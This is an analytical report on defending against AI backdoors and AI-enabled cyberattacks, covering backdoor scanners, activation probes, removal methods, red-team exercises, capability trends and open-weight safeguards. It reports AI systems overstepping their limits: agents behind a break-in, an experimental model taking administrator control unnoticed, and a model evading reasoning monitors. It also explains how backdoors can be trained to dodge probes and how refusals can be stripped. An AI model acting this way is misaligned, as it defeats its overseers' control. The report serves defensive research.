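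The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one clean model in 11,000, for half of the flagged models to be poisoned. To establish a rate that low with 95% confidence, researchers would have to scan about 33,000 clean models without a false alarm, and the published test covered 13.

Passing the scan is more informative. A model's chance of being poisoned would fall from one in 10,000 to about one in 99,000, because only one poisoned model in ten gets through. But the 90% detection rate applies only to the kinds of backdoor the scanner was built to find. Microsoft's scanner is also free for anyone to download, so an attacker can test a poisoned model against it before uploading the model.

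A second test with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. It would flag about eight of the nine poisoned models and only about ten of the clean ones that the first test had flagged, so nearly half of the models flagged by both tests would be poisoned. The comparison with a clean relative might be such a test, since it relies on different evidence.

The same scanner is far more useful when there is already reason to suspect a model. Suppose a bank is considering 100 models from unknown uploaders, and ten are poisoned. The scanner would flag nine of the poisoned models and about one clean one, so about 90% of its warnings would be right. Knowing where a model came from therefore makes a scan easier to interpret, though origin alone can't show whether the model is clean.

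### Reading activations while the model runs

Scanning happens before anyone uses the model. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations while it works, so it can raise an alarm the moment a trigger has an effect. In its simplest form, a probe multiplies the activations h by a set of learned numbers w and adds up the results:

score = w · h

If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can block the answer or call in a human. The calculation takes almost no compute compared with running the model.

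Researchers have to choose w so that it separates normal behaviour from malicious behaviour. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues did this for sleeper-agent models using pairs of contrasting texts unrelated to the particular backdoor. They found w from the difference between the model's activations on the two sides of each pair. Matsuoka reports that their probes predicted, with scores above 99%, when the model was about to misbehave. These scores measure how consistently a probe ranks triggered prompts above ordinary ones. The share of false alarms in daily use also depends on where the operator sets the threshold.

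A probe can't help much with an audit before release, because there is nothing unusual to detect until the trigger appears. Bullwinkel and colleagues criticise probes for this reason, arguing that a defender won't have a set of prompts that activate the backdoor. The criticism doesn't apply to a probe that runs on every request in daily use, where the attacker eventually has to supply the trigger. However, that probe would find the backdoor only when somebody tries to use it.

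The scores above 99% also come from backdoors that nobody had designed to evade a probe. An attacker who knows w can train the backdoor with a penalty for high probe scores, so that the model learns to misbehave while scoring low. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model represents each token with 4,096 numbers at each layer, and a simple probe measures only one direction in that space, so the model could carry the signal in the other 4,095.

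The attacker in Haselhorst and colleagues' experiment faced a harder task because it had to keep the activations close to those of the clean related model at every layer. A defender can make the attack harder by keeping the probe secret or by using several probes at different layers. Secrecy is weak protection against an insider, who may have access to the probe as well as the training data.

A probe can also miss a backdoor that nobody tried to hide. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers planted a harmless backdoor for research. Three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French, and another three make it switch to German. Earlier work on these models found that the French trigger's signal travels through a part of the activations that ordinary language probes don't pick up.

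Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as a language or a topic. The researchers looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or requests for translation. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they found single features that identified the trigger almost perfectly.

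Many features responded reliably to the trigger, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Other features, in the main stream of information that passes from layer to layer, did affect it. In the best results for French, switching off selected features cut the rate of language changes by 79 percentage points, and switching on a single feature caused as many as 95% of untriggered prompts to continue in French. An auditor who finds a feature that responds to a backdoor's trigger may therefore need to find other features to disable the backdoor.

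These results come from researchers who knew the trigger and used it to choose the features. They also reached nearly perfect detection most easily when triggered examples made up about 1% of the autoencoders' training text, instead of the 0.02% in their normal mixture. An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor would have neither advantage. Antoun and colleagues also tried a model with 24 billion parameters, but their autoencoders did not train reliably at that size, and the leading commercial models are far larger.

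### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer could assume that every model is poisoned and try to remove any backdoor it might contain. False alarms would then matter less, provided the removal process does little harm to a clean model. Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors, as the sleeper agents experiment showed, so researchers have looked for more targeted methods.

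Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, disable backdoors that switch off a model's refusals by planting a second backdoor and then removing it. They teach a suspect model to answer harmful requests whenever a made-up word appears, then train it to refuse those same requests. Although the training uses only the made-up word, the attacker's trigger stops working too.

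They attribute this to the changes that triggers make inside a model. A random string, a Shakespearean style and an unusual sentence structure look very different, but each has to make the model comply instead of refuse. From the middle layers onwards, triggers of the same type changed the activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 on a scale where 1 means identical. Triggers of different types scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Training the model to resist one trigger therefore weakens the others.

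Iwahana and colleagues compared their method with existing ones on a poisoned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse when the attacker's trigger was present:

| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Compressing to 4 bits | 83% | 88% | 69% |
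| BEEAR, an earlier removal method | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

BEEAR nearly disabled the random string but also cut the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 out of 10 to 1.6. The dummy backdoor barely changed the Llama model's score. Results on two other model families were similar, though one, Mistral, lost about half a point. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain words and used 99 test requests, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

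The main weakness is that the defender has to know what the backdoor is for. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy backdoor that made the model insult its users, removing it did not reliably remove another backdoor that switched off refusals. A defender could plant several dummies for different purposes, but this would take more resources and put the model's quality at more risk. Iwahana and colleagues didn't test an attacker who designs a backdoor to work differently from the likely dummies.

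In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) search for words that make the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless, then disable the neurons most involved. Disabling about 0.1% of the neurons cut the attack's success rate by more than 95% on six open models, which kept about 97% of their normal performance. The method also covers backdoors that an attacker creates by editing the weights directly, which may leave no poisoned examples for Microsoft's scanner to extract.

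Both methods look promising against backdoors that unlock forbidden answers. But Hu and colleagues poisoned command-line agents to download and run the attacker's program, and a defender thinking only about refusals would have no reason to plant the right dummy. A defender also can't confirm that an unknown backdoor is gone, because the only direct test requires the trigger. And the publisher's signature would no longer match the treated model.

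### Planting flaws to test the people who look for them

In most of these experiments, researchers looked for backdoors they had planted themselves, often knowing what kind of trigger they had used. Microsoft's scanner did well on models its developers had backdoored, but it flagged none of the 18 backdoored models that Sun and colleagues tested, which used a kind of trigger it was not built to detect. A better test is a blind exercise, in which one team plants a flaw and another tries to find it without being told what it is.

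The organisers of a 2024 competition on detecting hidden triggers released five Llama-2 models, each with a different secret string that unlocked harmful answers, and challenged entrants to find the strings. Haselhorst and colleagues later tried their own method on two of the models. They couldn't recover the strings, but requests for help with crimes such as cyberattacks and bomb-making scored highest, which suggested that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals. Exercises can also ask auditors to uncover any kind of hidden behaviour, not just triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues describe this broader auditing as feasible but labour-intensive.

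An exercise should include clean models as well as poisoned ones, or it can't measure false alarms. The team searching for backdoors also shouldn't know how many models are poisoned. If the team knows that exactly five of ten models are poisoned, there are 252 possible answers, so a guess has a 1 in 252 chance of sorting them all correctly. If the team doesn't know the number, there are 1,024 possible answers. Even then, testing ten models can only show that a team does better than guessing. Measuring the rates that the base-rate calculation needs would take far more models.

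Banerjee and Aarne want the American government to fund this kind of research, in which one team attacks models and another audits them. They also propose exercises at the leading AI companies, run by the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies. Government teams would try to break into the systems that hold training data and run training. Specialist companies, such as Gray Swan AI, Palisade Research and Trail of Bits, would start with some access and try to sabotage or subvert a model. Banerjee and Aarne divide the work this way because few people are good at both kinds of attack.

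Banerjee and Aarne recommend first giving the attackers full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time. Later rounds would remove these advantages one at a time, to find the point at which the company's defenders start to detect and stop the attack. The attackers would work on copies of the training system, because poisoning a real training run could cost the company millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne admit that copies may not be realistic enough.

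They are also unsure how to test an attack on pretraining data. Later training may remove the poison, so the team would have to follow a model through its whole development to learn whether the attack worked. If the poison survived, the company might have to start the training run again. Without such a test, they leave out the kind of poisoning that an outsider could most easily attempt.

The programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in its second year. By the third year, the government could require participation from developers that hold large federal contracts or count as critical infrastructure. It would classify the detailed results to avoid giving attackers a guide, and share general lessons among the companies.

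The precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a classified 1997 Department of Defense exercise. A red team from the National Security Agency simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure, using only publicly available tools and ordinary equipment. The red team found the defences inadequate even against this fairly simple attack. Banerjee and Aarne credit the exercise with prompting the creation of the organisation that eventually became US Cyber Command.

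The comparison is strongest for the part of their proposal that involves breaking into companies, because the 1997 team broke into networks. It is weaker for poisoned models. A red team knows at once whether it has entered a network, but if auditors miss the flaw in a poisoned model, they may have lacked skill, or no available method may have worked. The organisers could tell these apart by giving the same models to several independent teams, and by revealing the trigger afterwards so that each team can check whether its tools would have responded to it.

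Splitting the exercise also means that no team would attempt the whole attack. One team would show that it can reach the training data, and another would show what it could do with that access, but the company would not learn whether its staff would notice an intruder who breaks in, changes a few hundred documents and leaves. If the separate exercises show that each half of the attack is possible, a joint exercise on a copy of the training system could test this.

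## Do tests and safeguards improve as fast as offensive capability?

A defence that works on this year's models may fail on next year's, and defenders can keep up in one respect while falling behind in another. A test keeps pace if it still separates stronger models from weaker ones, and a safeguard does if it takes attackers more effort to defeat as the model behind it becomes more useful to them. Integrity checks have to work on the largest models in use, not only on small laboratory models. Someone also has to act on the results in time. Zero Energy clearly separated GPT-6 Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI published the result three months after OpenAI released Astra.

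### How fast offence improves

AISI tracks offensive capability with the cyber time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method. The tasks are self-contained exercises, such as taking a program apart to find its weaknesses or exploiting a website. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It gives each model 2.5 million tokens per task, then uses the model's success rates across all the tasks to estimate the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

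AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows in t months by a factor of 2^(t/d). In November 2025 AISI put d at 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, the two rates give:

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

A year-old assessment therefore understates the horizon by a factor of about 2.8 at the slower rate and 5.9 at the faster one. If the best model could handle 16-minute tasks when a company assessed its risks, the best model a year later would handle tasks of about 45 or 94 minutes. Help Net Security reports that in December 2026 the NCSC's Peter Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. That advice is reasonable given these growth rates.

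Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. The two models came from different companies, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains are not limited to one family of models. AISI could not tell whether the results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI also could not measure the jump precisely, because the models had nearly exhausted the tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI keeps the limit so that results stay comparable over time, but without it the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

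The estimates have other weaknesses. AISI has few human timings for the longest tasks, and different experts might have been faster or slower. The curve also rests on a small number of models, although the estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model before Mythos Preview is left out. The main weakness is that the tasks cover a narrow set of skills. A model that can work on a puzzle for twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous to a defended company, and AISI says its data can't show how these abilities carry over to real targets.

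Other researchers have found similar rates. Peters (2025) measured a doubling time of about five months across five sets of cyber tasks in June 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a later study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm. Lyptus worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. METR's results implied a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general when AISI made its comparison.

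These studies found similar growth rates but very different time horizons. Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 completed six-minute tasks half the time, whereas Lyptus put two models from early 2026 at about three hours. Together, these figures would mean a thirtyfold rise, or nearly five doublings, in well under a year, much faster than either study's own trend. The gap is probably due to Peters giving models a single attempt while Lyptus gave them two million tokens. Horizons are therefore comparable only within one study. The similar growth rates are some evidence that the rate is right, but the studies are not fully independent because they share METR's basic method and probably many of the same models.

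### How long a test lasts

Designers of cyber tests have to aim at models that don't exist yet. Zero Energy took five months to build. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon grows in that time by:

2^(5/4.7) ≈ 2.1

A cyber range designed to be twice as hard as today's best model can handle would therefore be about as hard as the best model could handle when the range opened. This is a rough estimate, because nobody has measured the ranges' difficulty on the time-horizon scale.

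| Test | What its builders found or expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | No public model had finished it before April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview finished it that month |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview could not finish it in April 2026 | A later checkpoint of the same model did, about a month later |
| Zero Energy | No model released in 2026 would finish it | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra finished it the first time AISI used it |

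Engadget quotes Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026, but progress still outran them, cursdeguvernare.ro reports. AISI also sees no sign that the acceleration will slow, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. This is not evidence that the acceleration will continue, but after underestimating progress all year, AISI has good reason to allow a wider margin of error in its forecasts.

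Cooling Tower is the most difficult case for planning a testing schedule, because the model that solved it had the same name as the one that had failed, and no new release came between them. A test result therefore applies only to the checkpoint tested, and a developer who tests only before each launch could miss a large improvement between launches.

Developers can replace tests that are no longer useful. OpenAI retired CVE-Bench along with its saturated capture-the-flag set. Models have not yet saturated several of the newer tests. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI also built Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 challenges on the kinds of software that confine untrusted code and control network traffic in its own systems. All but one of the flaws are zero-days, which avoids contamination. Astra solved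 10 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

How long a test stays useful also depends on how it is scored. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of ten long attack tasks, Astra solved nine at least once, so a better model could solve only one more. Astra's average success rate was 59%, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a later model could still improve on Astra's result. Zero Energy can still compare models by cost and time, although two of them now always succeed.

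There are too few of the hardest challenges to estimate success rates precisely. Neither OpenAI model solved any of FrontierCyber's seven Elite tasks, but a true success rate as high as 35% on similar tasks would be consistent with that result (1 − 0.05^(1/7), the 95% upper bound). Harder tests are also harder to mark. SEC-Bench Pro tests whether models can find flaws in browser engines. OpenAI found that the benchmark's public grader could not reliably determine whether a model had found the intended flaw, so OpenAI added a second AI agent to check.

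Tests made from newly disclosed flaws are the easiest to renew. OpenAI could rebuild ExploitBench from three months of published V8 flaws, and more flaws keep appearing. AISI has no equally quick way to replace a simulated company network, which needs designers and reviewers. On present evidence, tests of separate skills can probably keep pace with offensive capability if somebody pays to refresh them, while tests of whole intrusions are falling behind.

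### What a safeguard costs to defeat

Safeguards have improved, in some cases substantially. In OpenAI's tests of prompt injection hidden in outside content, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of attacks and Astra resisted 99.79%, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Prompt injection tests are also becoming less informative. OpenAI has dropped two older sets because recent models score too high on them.

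In AISI's biology tests, the time needed for a jailbreak rose 40-fold between two systems over six months. Two systems are too few to establish a trend, but that rate would be a doubling about every five weeks, much faster than the growth of the cyber time horizon. AISI's tests of cyber safeguards show no similar rise. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports AISI's overall view that safeguards appear to be improving, even though its testers got past every one.

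Once an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, they can use it until the developer notices. If finding one takes six hours both this year and next, while the time horizon grows 5.9-fold, the same six hours would give the attacker a model that can do tasks 5.9 times as long. By that measure, safeguards keep up only if the effort needed to break them grows at least as fast as the model's ability.

New models also don't always keep the safety gains of earlier ones. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the system card, OpenAI found before releasing GPT-6.2 that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened. It changed what the models would refuse in high-risk cases, but he says this only partly repaired the loss. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch some attempts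 at sabotage, but OpenAI relies heavily on this monitoring, and it has become weaker with two successive models.

### Integrity checks on the largest models

Signatures easily keep pace because hashing time grows only in proportion to file size and, as Kliukovkin found, can be tiny compared with download time.

Three attempts to find backdoors by looking inside a model used models much smaller than DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Microsoft tested its scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters, so DeepSeek R1 is about 48 times as large as the largest of them. Haselhorst and colleagues stayed below 10 billion, and Antoun and colleagues had trouble training their autoencoders at 24 billion. The leading developers of closed models don't publish the sizes of their models.

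Some scanners might still work on larger models. Larger models tend to memorise more of their training data, which could help a scanner that relies on the model leaking that data. But a few hundred poisoned documents also make up a smaller share of a larger model's training data. Only a test on a very large model would settle which effect matters more.

OpenAI reports that it encrypted Astra's saved checkpoints and tightened access to them. Encryption makes theft harder, and it can expose later tampering if it includes an authentication check. It would do nothing about poison already introduced through the training data.

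### The pause and the delayed release of Astra

Events in August 2026 give rare evidence on whether a test result can change what a developer does. OpenAI evaluated Astra early that month and concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told the White House, and suggests this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

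The break-in at Hugging Face in July had already led to a separate pause. OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and its September announcement give the length of the main delays:

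| What OpenAI held back | How long |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet the new rules | From 7 August until each piece of work complied |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Astra's most advanced cyber abilities | Only a small group of testers had access at first, with vetted defenders to follow |

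OpenAI did not say when the hold on the largest run began. If it began on 19 July, when OpenAI learned that its agents were behind the break-in, it lasted 40 days. The length of the release delay is also unknown, because OpenAI had not announced a release date before it released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon grows by about 14% in 27 days, so the delay was short even for this field.

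In that time, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and removed shared services of the kind the agents had exploited. From 7 August it monitored every use of Astra with tools, whereas it had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest. It also required new models to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, before staff could use them as coding agents. For customers, it added a monitor that can pause a task when the model appears to exceed its authority.

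A break-in prompted the training pause, and staff had let the tests continue after a warning in June. The evaluations of Astra, however, led to new restrictions before release, and OpenAI acted on a result it considered only preliminary. The episode is therefore good evidence that testing can change a decision about a finished or nearly finished model, but weaker evidence that a company will heed a warning before something goes wrong.

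### Can a company judge its own safeguards?

OpenAI decided both that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that during the pause the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets the standards for both decisions. The policy needed revision because most of it dated from 2023, but a company that can change a standard while trying to meet it has a conflict of interest.

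Anthropic, by contrast, said on 14 August that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after staff accidentally gave them internet access. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had better safeguards or judged them more generously.

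In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if a model became too capable for the company to control. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. This is a serious argument against a long pause by one company, but it is much less persuasive against a pause of a few weeks, since OpenAI took one and still released Astra in early September.

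Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than fix the length in advance. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, also thought OpenAI's effort was genuine, but said that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment from inside the company. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes market pressure a stronger concern. On verification, Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that an experimental version of Astra had gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure without staff noticing at once.

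Outsiders had some part in the decision, but none had the power to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. Astra went through a voluntary White House review, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that officials asked for no changes to its safeguards. The government had not published details of the review, so the absence of objections is hard to interpret. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards, but OpenAI set the criteria for what counted as a severe jailbreak. Outside evidence on Astra's ability is stronger, because AISI designed and scored Zero Energy itself.

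*OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported on 29 September that GPT-6.1 would probably be late, as well as Astra.

### The case for optimism

Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and also behaved better on several measures. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Models can therefore become more capable without becoming less safe, although Astra's record in AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks is a reason not to rely on one developer's measures.

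The same abilities help defenders. After Astra broke into a browser and an operating system in OpenAI's tests, OpenAI had it write reports and patches for the flaws and sent the findings to the software's maintainers. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. A defender who finds a flaw this way before an attacker does can fix it permanently.

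Defenders also don't have to match every gain in the time horizon. An attacker still has to get in and avoid detection, and being able to work alone for longer doesn't help a model attack a server that its owner has taken offline. Haigh says that the tools and standards to protect organisations from AI-powered attacks already exist, according to Infosecurity Magazine. His list includes passkeys, tested backups, taking old systems offline if their owners can't patch or monitor them, and dealing with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. He acknowledges that none of this advice is new, and it still hasn't been applied on many of the networks that the NCSC sees.

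## What do these defences achieve once a comparable model can be downloaded?

Most of the safeguards described so far work only while the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Once a developer publishes the weights, an attacker can run the model on a private machine, where the developer can't see the requests or answers. Red-teaming and integrity monitoring are still useful after that, but against fewer threats.

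### Why safeguards lapse when the weights are public

Classifiers are separate from the model, so someone who downloads it can run it without them. The developer can't monitor or ban that person either, because they don't need an account to use the model. The developer of a closed model can also repair its safeguards after a red team finds a jailbreak, as OpenAI did after each round of AISI's tests, or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes the loss of these options as permanent once the weights are released, because people can copy and share the files.

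Trained refusals are part of the weights, so a downloaded model keeps them. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and a small set of examples can be enough to undo the refusals (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*). Another technique, abliteration, edits the weights directly to suppress refusals. Anthropic's researchers applied it to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI) released in August 2026. The altered model refused less and could still do most of its normal tasks (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

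Attackers may not need to alter the model at all. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never past those of Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and they tried only simple techniques, whereas AISI's experts have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested. However, another tester, Irregular, also found GLM-5.3 permissive. It refused none of Irregular's 13 offensive scenarios, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. The worst model in Scale's test of misuse prompts was also open-weight, and it committed violations on 44% of them.

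A safeguard test is weak evidence of what an attacker can get from an open-weight model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. It added that people who run a model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it resists jailbreaks. Capability tests are still useful, and testers can run them on published weights without the developer's permission.

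Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model is one protection that can survive publication. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, removed cyber-related material from the training data and exercises for Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It failed twice as often as that version but still did better than its predecessor.

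Hacking draws on general programming skill, which limits what data filtering can achieve. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic didn't train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, and its hacking ability came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. An attacker might also be able to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model. AISI found data filtering effective on open-weight biology models, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

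Integrity monitoring doesn't stop attackers from removing refusals either. The altered copy would fail the developer's signature check, but attackers who altered it have no reason to run the check. The check protects people who want the genuine model. A defender who is tired of refusals might download an "uncensored" copy, which can't carry the original developer's valid signature, so the defender would have to trust the stranger who changed the weights.

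### How far open-weight models trail

The loss of safeguards matters most when the published model is nearly as capable as the best closed ones. To measure how far open-weight models lag behind, AISI matched each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. It tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out.

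AISI used 70 short tasks. A data analyst might manage the easiest 18, while the hardest eight require a decade or more of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI also ran the models ten times on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on the short tasks | Closest closed model on The Last Ones |
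|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This range understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on the simulated network, where it did worse than a model that was seven months older and had not been the best of its time. But defenders should plan around the best open-weight model, since attackers can choose which one to download.

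AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model that stalled, as GLM-5.2 did around step 11, lacked a particular hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. At the 4.7-month doubling time, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the best open-weight model can handle tasks about a third to just over half as long as those the best closed model can handle.

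The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a 45th as much. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that cost matters more than reliability to criminals, who can attack thousands of targets and make a profit even if most attempts fail. If each attempt costs c and a successful one earns G, the attacks pay for themselves when the success rate p is high enough:

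p > c ÷ G

The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report, puts the token cost of a simulated attack at $2 to $3 with an open DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol. If a break-in earned $1,000, a criminal would break even at a success rate of 0.2% to 0.3% with DeepSeek and 1.7% to 4.6% with GPT-6-Sol. Real costs would be higher, since criminals also pay for servers and for people to collect the money.

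Within weeks of AISI's tests, Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3, through its own service on 16 July. CAISI (2026) and AISI tested it together before the weights came out. It averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It also finished the network in one of ten runs, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

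Kimi K3 did worse at writing exploits: it achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the best closed models averaged 20. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later published the weights.

### Did the preparation window close on time?

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar ability without the safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations, can be used to test this idea. If the lag is 4 to 7 months, the preparation time would end between August and November. However, AISI had warned that its figures couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

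Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anyone could therefore download the model from about the end of August, between four and five months after Anthropic's announcement. The table compares Mythos Preview with the open-weight results, all from tests with the models' safeguards off or not in the way:

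| Test | Claude Mythos Preview | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Full exploits on ExploitBench | 56 of 410 attempts | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 |
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 22 | Kimi K3: 17 |
| The Last Ones, completed runs | 3 of 10 | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 |

On ExploitBench the two models succeeded in 13.7% and 12.2% of attempts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But GLM-5.3 came out later, so contamination may have raised its score more. Irregular found signs of memorisation in another test, in which GLM-5.3 had to find flaws planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used code it remembered. In a separate test, it kept using remembered code after Irregular had explicitly forbidden this.

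GLM-5.3 did some things that memorisation can't explain. Working with Anthropic's researchers, it found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, at a cost of $20.40 and with 20 minutes of human attention.

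Open-weight models were further behind on whole intrusions. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, closer to the 16 of Opus 4.6, a February model, than to Mythos Preview's 22. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multistage scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* compares this with GPT-6 Astra's nine out of ten in a similar but not identical test.

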